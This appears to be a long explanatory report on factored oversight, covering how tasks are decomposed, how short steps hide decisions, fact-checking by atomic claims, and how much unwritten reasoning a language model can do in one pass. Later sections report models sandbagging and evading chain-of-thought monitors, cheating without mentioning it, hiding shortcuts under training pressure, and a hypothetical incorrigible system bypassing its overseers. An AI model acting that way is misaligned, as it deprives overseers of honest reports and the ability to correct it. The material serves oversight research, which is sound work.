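Many professionals don't say how they decided where to stop. Annett cites a survey of task analyses in which only half stated a stop rule. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) discusses the same survey, which covered about 90 studies from the defence and nuclear industries, and notes that the analyses varied in quality.

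Students find it hard to decide when to stop breaking down even simple tasks. In an experiment Annett describes, students learned the main features of the method, including the p × c criterion, and then analysed how to make a cup of tea or paint a door. They did poorly, especially at building a hierarchy, and better training improved their work but didn't remove all the problems. Huddlestone and Stanton list deciding when to stop among the difficulties. They also advise caution, because the students had only a few hours of training and beginners can be expected to make mistakes.

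Adams, Rogers and Fisk report in *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis* that beginners most often decided how far to divide a task based on their own knowledge or the task's complexity, while some simply wanted to be detailed or to keep things simple. Their analyses went deeper after they had received instructions. Analysts who listed all the main goals before dividing any of them produced narrower and deeper trees than those who followed one goal all the way down before starting the next. Experienced analysts, too, sometimes produced trees that were broader or narrower than the literature recommends.

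Agreement on how to divide a task can be much higher when the work has an established structure. Three research surgeons, each with more than eight years' experience, independently broke down the same operations into tasks and subtasks. Their average agreement on the subtasks was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But surgeons learn operations as a series of recognised stages, and nobody has defined such stages for deciding whether a trial's patients resemble a hospital's.

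Some teams avoid the problem by deciding together. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers analysed how nurses in Kenya feed sick infants through a tube, and stopped dividing the task when they all agreed they had enough detail for their purpose. This kind of consensus produces one tree but doesn't show where each researcher would have stopped alone.

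None of these studies measured how often two competent analysts stop at the same depth when they apply the p × c criterion separately. A committee could find out by having two people divide the same question independently and comparing where they stop. It should look first at the steps that only one of them divided.

### Estimating the risk of a step nobody has examined

The main difficulty for oversight is that the committee needs p and c to decide whether to divide a step, but it divides the step to find out how it might go wrong. If a doctor who answers step 3 out of habit puts p at 0.001, the step scores €18,000 and passes without being divided.

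Annett accepts that analysts often lack data and have to estimate both quantities, and that interviewing experts may be the only practical way to do so. These estimates vary for reasons unrelated to the step. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, point out that two teachers may think equally well of an essay but grade it differently. Similarly, two doctors might both consider step 3 "fairly safe", but one writes 0.01 and the other 0.1, which changes the score tenfold.

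The harm from an error is also easy to underestimate when it comes much later. Boring and Joe cite a review of nuclear plant events that involved 270 human errors. Earlier errors, such as faults in design and maintenance or a failure to correct known problems, were four times as common as errors with an immediate effect.

They also discuss the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where a blowout in 2010 caused the largest oil spill in US history. A month before the accident, workers had pulled pipe through a closed rubber seal in the blowout preventer, the device meant to close off the well in an emergency. Witnesses saw pieces of rubber come up in the drilling fluid, but apparently nobody tested the seal afterwards. Carrying on may have looked like a routine decision, and someone applying the p × c criterion could easily have left it as a single step.

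The best reply is that the criterion needs only rough estimates. The committee can begin with the cost, c, which it can estimate from how much a different answer to the step would change the recommendation, without knowing which answer is right. If the change is small, p hardly matters. Step 9, for example, stays within the €20,000 limit even if its estimate is certain to be wrong. If the change is large, the committee can assume that p is high until someone provides evidence that it is low.

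For step 3 to pass, p would have to be at most about 1 in 900. To be 95% confident of that, the committee would need to see the doctor answer about 2,700 similar questions without a mistake. Nobody has such a record, so the committee should divide the step no matter how sure she feels.

The committee can also revise the tree as answers come in, because one answer can make a mistake in another step less serious. *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification* recommends erring on the side of more depth, since an analyst can always go back to the coarser version. In oversight, more depth means that somebody has to check more steps.

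An experiment that Annett witnessed suggests a way to learn about p without first understanding the step. Skilled operators in a plant were unsure which cues they used to make an important decision. By blocking some sources of information, researchers found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. The committee could similarly give the doctor tables for two imaginary hospitals that differ only in how many patients have kidney disease. If she says "yes" to both, even though nearly all the patients in one have it, she is probably not taking kidneys into account.

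A test like this works only if someone suspects that kidneys matter. Error rates from power plants also describe only honest mistakes. An AI system that has learned to get false answers past its overseers may put them in the steps that the committee considers safe. Step 1 scored €18,000 because people rarely swap two numbers by accident, but that rate doesn't measure how often such a system would misreport them. Since a false answer there would cost €18 million, someone should compare the figures with the published trial, even though the step takes only a minute.

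## How a short step can hide a decision that matters

Kieras's notation allows "Make up your mind" as a single operator, whose only output is a result that the user holds in memory. The rest of the model can describe every keystroke accurately and still contain nothing about how the user decided. Step 3 of the hospital's tree also hides a decision, because the doctor's "yes" leaves no record of what she counted as similar enough.

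### Placeholder operators and the yellow pad

Kieras had good reasons to allow placeholder operators like this one. Nobody can fully describe how a person reads, finds a bug in a program or chooses the best wording for a sentence, and a designer who is comparing two programs rarely needs such a description. Someone working from a marked-up page has to read the marks whichever program she uses, so the analyst can write "look at document" without describing how she reads. Any error in the estimated reading time affects both programs equally.

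The same shortcut can fail with POET, an editor whose users often had to think up search strings, short pieces of text that would take them to the right line. An analyst can bypass this process too, with an operator called "think up find string". But if POET is being compared with an editor that needs few searches, the result depends largely on how hard it is to think up a string, which the analyst has decided not to study. Kieras warns that the bypass could then produce "seriously misleading results". His rule is to bypass a process only if a full analysis of it would be irrelevant to the design.

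Kieras suggests the "yellow pad" method for analysts who disagree about how many moments of thought a task contains. The analyst imagines that the user has already done all the difficult thinking and written the results on a pad. Those results, such as tab positions and search strings, become part of the task description, and the model contains only quick glances at the pad. Two analysts will then get much the same total, because they have moved the thinking they disagreed about out of the steps.

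A committee can tidy an oversight tree in the same way. Suppose doctors keep disagreeing about step 3, so the hospital's committee adds a rule to the instructions that two groups of patients count as similar if their average ages differ by less than 15 years. Step 3 is now a subtraction. The average ages are 74 and 61, a difference of 13 years, so the answer is "yes", and any overseer can confirm it in seconds. But the committee chose the 15-year limit, and chose to leave out kidney disease. With a limit of 10 years, the answer would be "no" and the hospital would keep drug A. No overseer will question the limit, because it is in the instructions and not in a step.

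Kieras tells analysts to keep track of what is on the pad by listing every placeholder operator and every judgment call, and then to check whether their conclusions would change radically if they had judged differently. A committee that did the same would treat its instructions as part of the reasoning and add "Why 15 years?" to the tree as a question.

### Intuitions that nobody can divide

Sometimes a short step hides a decision because the person making it cannot break it into smaller steps. Christiano suspected that questions could not be divided below some scale, perhaps that of questions a person can answer intuitively in twenty seconds without being able to add any detail. Most such answers may be right, but some may be extremely unreliable. His example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An adversary could arrange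 an argument so that its most important step relies on such an intuition.

Christiano proposed four safeguards, which leave the intuition whole and change what surrounds it:

- Ask the question in many randomly varied versions, so that the answer does not depend on an accident of wording.
- Examine the question abstractly, looking for reasons why intuition may be unreliable in this case.
- Treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment convinces someone that an act is extraordinarily important, that is compelling evidence but not overwhelming.
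- Collect the person's answers to a range of similar questions, and draw a conclusion from all of them together.

For step 3, the committee could show the doctor the same two tables in several layouts, along with tables for thirty invented hospitals with older, younger, healthier and sicker patients. It could ask a pharmacologist who has not seen the tables whether a doctor's sense of similarity is a good guide for drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. It could also count the doctor's "yes" as a reason to switch, but not as a conclusive one.

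These safeguards work best against erratic intuitions. A doctor who firmly believes that heart drugs act the same way in older patients will say "yes" in every layout, and her answers about the invented hospitals will look consistent. The pharmacologist is more likely to catch her mistake, because he may not share the belief. Christiano recognised that varying the details removes only accidental failures and leaves the cases where the core intuition is itself the weakness. If an intuition passed all four checks, he was not sure on what grounds anyone could still call it a weakness, but he did not think it was obvious that people should feel reassured.

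### Questions missing from the tree

The choice of decomposition can also hide a decision. All ten of the hospital's questions compare giving drug B to everyone with giving it to no one. None covers giving it only to the 450 patients a year who have healthy kidneys, which might prevent most of the deaths at much less risk. Whoever wrote the root question as "Should the hospital replace drug A with drug B?" ruled that option out before anyone answered a step, so even if every overseer answers correctly, the hospital will overlook what may be its best option.

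Wentworth argues that watching a tree at work will not reveal such gaps, because only someone who already knows the right questions can see that one is missing. He thinks a problem put into words is already a stand-in for the real one, and that employees often solve the wrong problem even after their boss explains it in detail. A defender of HCH replied that the person at the top could pass the whole question, unaltered, to many teams, who would approach it in different ways and criticise each other's work. That would help the hospital if one team thought of separating the patients by kidney function. Wentworth saw no reason to expect the teams to produce a complete list, since they face the same difficulty as the person who asked them.

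### Harmless steps that combine badly

In another of Christiano's examples, each step is innocuous but the sequence causes a problem. An overseer who is trying to help a user asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The resulting system pursues its own estimate of what the user values, instead of following her instructions and helping her to notice mistakes. Christiano calls such behaviour incorrigible and says the overseer created it by accident.

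In the hospital's version, the first question might be what the hospital cares about most, and the answer is preventing deaths. The next question is what would prevent the most deaths, and the answer is to move every patient to drug B tonight. A system that acts on this answer bypasses the committee, although no overseer decided that it should. If the first answer left something out, such as a patient's right to refuse a new drug, the second step does not put it back.

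Smaller steps would not help, because an overseer who sees only one of the two questions has nothing to object to. Christiano thought that overseers would need not only good sense but also an understanding of which kinds of search for the best action lead to incorrigible behaviour, so that they could avoid them. He found it conceivable that a very cautious person could do this now, but he mostly relied on future progress in theory. The committee could at least add a question between the two, such as whether the system should act on its answer or report it, so that somebody would have to make that choice openly.

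### What fact-checkers lose when they divide a text

Automatic fact-checking provides some measurements of how much dividing a text can hide. Many systems split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, then look up evidence for each claim and combine the verdicts. These systems check finished statements of fact, so we can only infer that the results apply to steps in an argument, but a checker that sees one claim at a time is in much the same position as an overseer who sees one step at a time.

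Fact-checkers have no natural smallest unit either. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. The sentence divides into one claim for each state, but one could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists". For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test of automatic fact-checkers, ChatGPT and human annotators divided the same 277 sentences into claims. Their counts differed for 66 sentences, with ChatGPT finding more claims in 48 and fewer in 18.

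Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove a condition that makes a claim true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. One existing system extracts the claim "France has population of 64.5 million", which a checker will mark false if it finds a total that includes those departments. Another system keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim false. The paper's own method keeps the core claim and attaches the year and the territory as separate conditions, each of which can be right or wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, a small improvement over the other two systems, which differed by about 8.5 and 9 points.

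Other systems put the missing context back into each claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a language model fills in what pronouns refer to, restores relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds whatever the text presupposes. But as Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) describe in *DnDScore*, a restored claim again contains several facts, and the checker has to know which of them to judge.

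It is also hard to tell in advance which context matters. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a checker may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false. Another claim, that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, does not name the court, but the omission is harmless because only one court fits. They concluded that missing context is a problem only when restoring it would change the verdict.

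To find out how often that happens, they took claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers, had a language model rewrite each with as much context as possible, and searched separately for evidence on each version. Across four ways of extracting claims and two search engines, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, both versions had supporting evidence, but the evidence found for the short claim did not support the full one. For example, a checker could confirm that "Miller has been described as an architect" by finding a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about an architect of immigration policy. Some verdicts may have changed because the searches were separate, not because context was missing.

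Self-contained claims can each be true and still mislead when combined. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events into misleading stories. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy before they break up and she goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, although every statement is true. They scored how well checkers could tell true stories from rearranged ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A method that checked atomic facts scored 50.5, and methods that checked one sentence at a time scored 51.6 to 56.6. The language model used for the atomic checks scored 64.2 when it read the whole text.

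Reading the whole text therefore worked better, but still not well. Zheng and colleagues did better by checking the order of events as well as the facts, beating existing fine-grained methods by more than 8%. They could do this because they knew which relation to check.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that studies have long disagreed about whether dividing a claim improves the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) partly explain why in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and scored a language model's verdicts on the rumours from 0 to 1. When the model received hand-picked evidence for each smaller claim and the correct verdict on it, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.63. When it received only the evidence, its score was 0.55. On a second set of claims,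 where the model had neither, division lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. The only clear gain required correct answers to the steps, which an overseer does not have in advance.

The largest loss comes from a more rigid method. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small language models divide each claim under the headings who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst of 12 comparisons, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model also compared the evidence with the full claim before giving its verdict, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten comparisons in which dividing the claims had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss. A tree could include a similar step, in which someone rereads the original question alongside the collected answers.

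*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise reports that checking models did not perform best on fully atomic claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that dividing a claim preserves its truth. Even a division that preserves truth may change what a reader infers. The survey's evidence is more encouraging for arithmetic, such as the multiplication in the hospital's step 8. One system that compares financial claims with filed data accepted none of 600 false claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

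### Giving the step to several judges

One way to look for a hidden decision is to give the same step to several judges who do not talk to each other. If they have to make a choice that the step does not mention, some of them will probably choose differently. The test is easy to run, but it takes more judges than one might expect. If eight doctors in ten would answer "yes" to step 3, three doctors will all say "yes" about half the time:

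0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The committee would need 14 doctors to have a 95% chance of hearing at least one "no".

Disagreement does not prove that a step hides a decision, since one judge may have misread a table. Judges can also agree on a step that does hide one. Doctors who trained at the same time may share an assumption, and the rule about 15 years would produce perfect agreement by hiding the decision in the instructions. Discussion can also produce agreement that conceals a decision. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people mark which sentences contained a factual claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after they talked through their differences. They had probably become better at the task, but people who settle their differences may also just adopt a convention. The committee should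 therefore keep the answers its judges gave before they talked.

### Reversing the answer

Measuring how a step affects the root answer can also help find hidden decisions. Two precedents are Kieras's advice to try out different judgment calls and Metropolitansky and Larson's rule that missing context matters only if it changes the verdict.

Suppose the committee shows the answers to steps 1 to 9 to 50 of the hospital's doctors and managers, whose vote takes the place of step 10. Forty of them, or 80%, support switching to drug B. The committee then changes one answer at a time, each time to the most different answer that a competent judge could defend, and asks the same people to vote again. With invented votes, the results might be:

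| Step | Answer given | Most different defensible answer | Support for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: deaths per 100 patients | 12 on drug A, 9 on drug B | 11.8 and 9.2, with another way of counting dropouts | 78% |
| Step 2: trial design | Sound | Sound, but some patients could guess their drug | 78% |
| Step 3: similar patients | Yes | No | 30% |
| Step 4: serious side effects | No difference | Slightly more on drug B | 78% |
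| Step 5: interactions | None that matter | One, with a drug few patients take | 80% |
| Step 6: price of a course | €50 more for drug B | €60 more | 80% |
| Step 7: patients per year | 600 | 650 | 80% |
| Step 8: yearly cost difference | €30,000 | No other, since it is a multiplication | 80% |
| Step 9: changeover cost | €20,000 | €40,000 | 80% |

Reversing the answer to step 3 loses drug B 25 votes and its majority, while no other change loses it more than one vote. The committee now knows to focus on step 3, though it doesn't yet know which answer is right.

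The test must use only defensible answers. Support would also collapse if the committee swapped the two death rates in step 1, but no competent reader of the trial would swap them, so the result would show only that step 1 matters, not that it contains a choice. This limit is also the test's main weakness, because somebody has to realise that another answer is defensible. A committee that had heard only from the confident doctor might never try "no". It would do better to collect answers from independent judges first and then use the ones that differ most.

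Changing one answer at a time can also miss a pair of steps when either one is enough to support the result. Suppose a pharmacist and a kidney specialist each say that drug B is safe for patients with weak kidneys, and the voters are satisfied with either opinion. Reversing one opinion doesn't change the result, but reversing both might. Nine steps make 36 pairs, which a committee could test, but 100 steps make 4,950. Reversing answers also can't reveal a question that nobody asked, such as whether to give drug B only to patients with healthy kidneys.

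### Asking for a reason that others can check

Finally, the committee can ask the judge for a reason that somebody else could confirm without relying on her judgment. For example, a pharmacist can look up whether "Drug B leaves the body through the liver, so weak kidneys do not matter" is correct. A doctor who can say only "They seem similar enough to me" is relying on an undivided intuition, and the committee should either find someone who can divide the step or use Christiano's safeguards.

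It helps to let judges mark what they have added. Metropolitansky and Larson's system puts inferred words in brackets, and extracts no claim from a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model can likewise answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of forcing a claim. With brackets, the doctor's answer to step 3 could be "yes [assuming that kidney function makes no difference]", and the committee would see the decision at once.

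A reason also has to support the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Dey and Collomosse tested a small Llama model that judged 67.4% of the claims in one collection correctly. According to an automatic check, the evidence it cited supported only 29.7% of the claims it accepted. When the model divided each claim under the six headings, that share rose to 72.5%, but its accuracy fell to 51.4%. A committee that compared only the quality of the reasons would have chosen the less accurate method.

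Even a true and relevant reason may leave out the fact that defeats it. A pharmacist could confirm the doctor's point about how drug B acts on the heart, but that point would still leave out the kidneys. Dey and Collomosse list this among the failures they don't expect their method to fix.

Asking for reasons can also count against good judges, such as a translator who cannot explain her choices but is right more often than a colleague who can cite a rule. The reason people give may not be the one that led to their decision. Kieras warns that people have very limited awareness of their own mental processes, and advises analysts to watch what users do instead of relying on what they say. A language model's stated reason should be treated with similar caution, because the model may have done part of the computation without writing it down.

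## How much unwritten reasoning fits into one step of a language model

When a language model answers step 3 of the hospital's tree with a single "yes", some of the computation behind the answer is not written down. Nobody can say how much reasoning goes into a doctor's intuition if she cannot break it into smaller steps, but researchers can calculate a limit on a model's unwritten reasoning from the design of its network. They can also measure how hard a problem the model can solve when it has to answer immediately.

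### What counts as one step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through the whole network once, which is called a forward pass. A step of one token is therefore usually also a step of one pass. A written sentence, like the lines that Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked, may take 20 or 30 passes. A call, which is one request to the model and its full reply, may take thousands. Meyerson and colleagues treated each call as a step when their system solved the Towers of Hanoi.

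An overseer can read what the model writes during a long call, but the model writes nothing partway through a pass. If the committee tells the model to answer step 3 with only "yes" or "no", the whole call may be a single pass, and the overseer sees only the answer.

### Why one pass is short and writing extends it

Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel and passes the results to the next. Calculations within a layer mostly cannot build on each other, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it writes a token. That token then becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so a model that writes down an intermediate result can start a new chain of operations from it.

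The limit applies to the number of steps that must be done in sequence, not to the total amount of work. In Christiano and colleagues' shuffling task, following one item through 63 repetitions takes 63 look-ups in a row. A machine that follows all 64 items at once does more look-ups in total but needs only six rounds. It works out where every item lands after two repetitions, applies that list to itself to get four, then eight, and so on, and combines the results along the way.

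*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer becomes more powerful as it is allowed to write more steps before answering. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the question's length n (as n² or n³, for example), the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A model with few layers and no written steps probably cannot solve all of them. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow networks cannot, for example, solve the problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

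These results describe what happens as questions get longer while the number of layers stays the same, but the tables in step 3 fit on one page. Merrill and Sabharwal's later *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) notes that earlier work had left it unclear to what extent a fixed number of layers is enough for short inputs. It also shows that a transformer can keep track of a changing state over a text of any length if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would then only double the number of layers.

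The theory describes what a network could in principle calculate, but the network may never learn to do it in training. The theory also gives no figure for how much unwritten reasoning any actual model can do in one step.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the longest chain is one pass through the model.

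They represent the network as a circuit in which each part does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the network's depth is that of the shallowest:

depth = minimum over circuits of (longest path in the circuit)

The definition excludes enormous circuits. Otherwise, someone could replace any network with a giant lookup table, as Saunders imagined doing with a low-bandwidth overseer, and the network would seem shallower than it is.

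Finding the shallowest circuit is likely to be intractable, so the team calculates an upper limit from the operations that the network actually uses. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. In one of their examples, a tiny network has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input and applies a simple function, which makes 2 operations in sequence. The second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the function, which makes 4. The output multiplies and adds, which makes 3. The total depth is

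2 + 4 + 3 = 9

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the same method gives at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to its depth. (These operations are single additions and multiplications, so the figures do not translate into a number of thoughts.)

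The result depends on which points count as readable. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore set a more specific rule. In Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text or code. The developers must also not have added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. With this rule, the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

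L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of a layer and S the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens:

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| The original model | 4,920 |
| Layers twice as wide | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers run twice for each token | 9,840 |
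| 1,000 steps of reasoning in unreadable internal states | 4,920,000 |

The last design feeds the network's internal state back into it without first turning it into words. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one were more than twice as deep. Depth in open models has grown slowly for years, so a change of design is a much greater concern than ordinary growth.

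Such a change may already have begun. Fortune (2026) covered reports in September that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped design, which runs some layers more than once for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping. Pachocki also said that the company's current leading models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues still think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They estimate that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth.

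### Problems that models solve without writing

Tests can measure how much reasoning a model does in one pass, within the limit set by its depth. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave models fairly easy mathematics problems to answer without a chain of thought. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, based on a typical entrant in a selective American school competition. Greenblatt thought these estimates were roughly reasonable.

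*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* attempts a similar measurement for Astra on 37 sets of tasks. Astra solved 77% of one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. But it scored at least 98% on ten sets, which made its limit hard to locate. A curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

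One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail those tasks, and concluded only that its horizon, if it has one, is probably above 8 minutes. That seems the safer conclusion, although the same post cites a figure of 30 minutes from the UK's AI Security Institute for mathematics alone.

The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to whether a model can do it in one pass. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could follow a chain of up to ten look-ups and make no mistakes, but it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar number puzzles.

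Counting the links in a chain of facts gives a more direct picture. In an informal test, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer each at least 20 times without writing any reasoning. Several of the questions ended in the same place. They asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city. Subramani then described the city less and less directly, so that each version added one fact to the chain:

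| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani put Astra's limit at four or five linked facts when some of them are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts could answer most such questions in less than two minutes, well below the 19-minute estimate. Perhaps a model can do more of the work on the mathematics problems in parallel, whereas it has to recall each fact in a chain before it can look for the next.

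Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact and feeds back much more information than one token holds. If so, two models of equal depth could differ considerably in how much unwritten reasoning they can do, so a limit on depth would be less reassuring than it sounds.

### What these limits mean for one written line

Four or five links would be enough for most of step 3. A model could recall that drug B leaves the body through the kidneys, notice that a quarter of the hospital's patients have kidney disease, infer that the drug would build up in them, and answer "no". A careful beginner would answer these as separate questions. A model could also skip all of them and answer "yes" because results for heart drugs usually carry over to older patients. Either answer is a single word that doesn't show how the model reached it.

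Adding lines does not necessarily help. A 25-token sentence takes 25 passes, and in an ordinary transformer the longest chain of unwritten reasoning is still one pass. But the model may have reached its answer in the first pass and written the rest to fit it.

Tokens can improve a model's score even when they contain no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave the network more positions at which to calculate. On a different test, a shorter list of numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

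How much hidden reasoning matters depends on what the overseer is worried about. Astra's estimated horizon falls from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half if it has to succeed 80% of the time, so she can't rely on long stretches of unwritten reasoning to produce a correct answer. This is less reassuring if she worries that the model is misleading her, since a plan that works half the time could still do damage.

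### Whether the written step reflects the computation

An overseer who reads a model's steps assumes that those steps influenced its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is unfaithful if it had no effect on the answer, or if a bias it does not mention affected the answer.

Dividing the question into subquestions was an early attempt to fix this. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared an ordinary chain of thought with two alternatives. The model answered subquestions either within a single text or in separate contexts that left out the rest of the problem. Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate answers, and the single text with subquestions fell between the other two methods on both measures. The experiment covered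 one model and four sets of questions, and models have changed so much since then that the size of the trade-off may be different now. The explanation for the gain in faithfulness probably still holds: a model given only a subquestion has less opportunity to fit its answer to a conclusion it was already likely to reach.

Later research examined when written reasoning is informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that used tasks on which models did well only if they wrote out their reasoning. The models struggled to do these tasks without a monitor noticing what they were doing, even when the researchers searched for prompts that would prevent it from noticing. This supports reading the chain of thought on hard tasks, but gives an overseer little information about tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and there are more of those tasks with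 Astra.

OpenAI found similar results in its own tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose without being detected, it succeeded, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid the monitor. Without such instructions, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks.

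A model can also omit something important without being told to hide it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests by the AI Security Institute in which models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the action wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model did write about whether an action counted as cheating before taking it, so an overseer reading those runs would have seen the decision.

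Some measures of a model's reasoning count only what the model writes. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that this applies to its figures for how often Astra reasons about how graders will judge it. A lower figure could mean that Astra thinks about its graders less, or that it writes about them less.

Training that penalises what a model writes could produce such a drop. If a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking as many without mentioning them. A monitor that reads only the text would record an improvement in both cases. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to be cautious about training on the chain of thought, and to consider not doing it, because it can make the reasoning harder to monitor.

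In factored oversight, an overseer who marks written steps can easily create the same pressure. If her marks are used in training, the model may learn to write steps she approves of while its computation changes less. The danger is smaller if she uses the marks only to choose between finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did with their scoring model. Measuring opaque serial depth would not reveal the problem either. Under Redwood's definition, penalising the reasoning does not change a model's depth, and garbled reasoning still counts as readable if the model originally learned to write ordinary text.

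### Reading the computation directly

If the text is unreliable, overseers might look inside the network. Unlike a doctor's intuition, everything a model computes in a pass exists as numbers that its developers can record. One simple method, the logit lens, converts the numbers from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Newer tools use a model trained to describe such numbers in sentences. For step 3, such a tool might show whether the numbers represented anything about kidneys before the model wrote "yes".

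OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team shifted its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, toward methods that researchers can test on safety problems in today's models. He was partly influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

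Translating internal activity into sentences raises the question of faithfulness again, because the translation may not match the computation. Sheffield and colleagues do not count text as a readable point if developers have strongly optimised it to encode a network's internal states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing any such text by asking questions about the computation whose answers the researchers already know, and seeing whether someone can answer them from the text alone.

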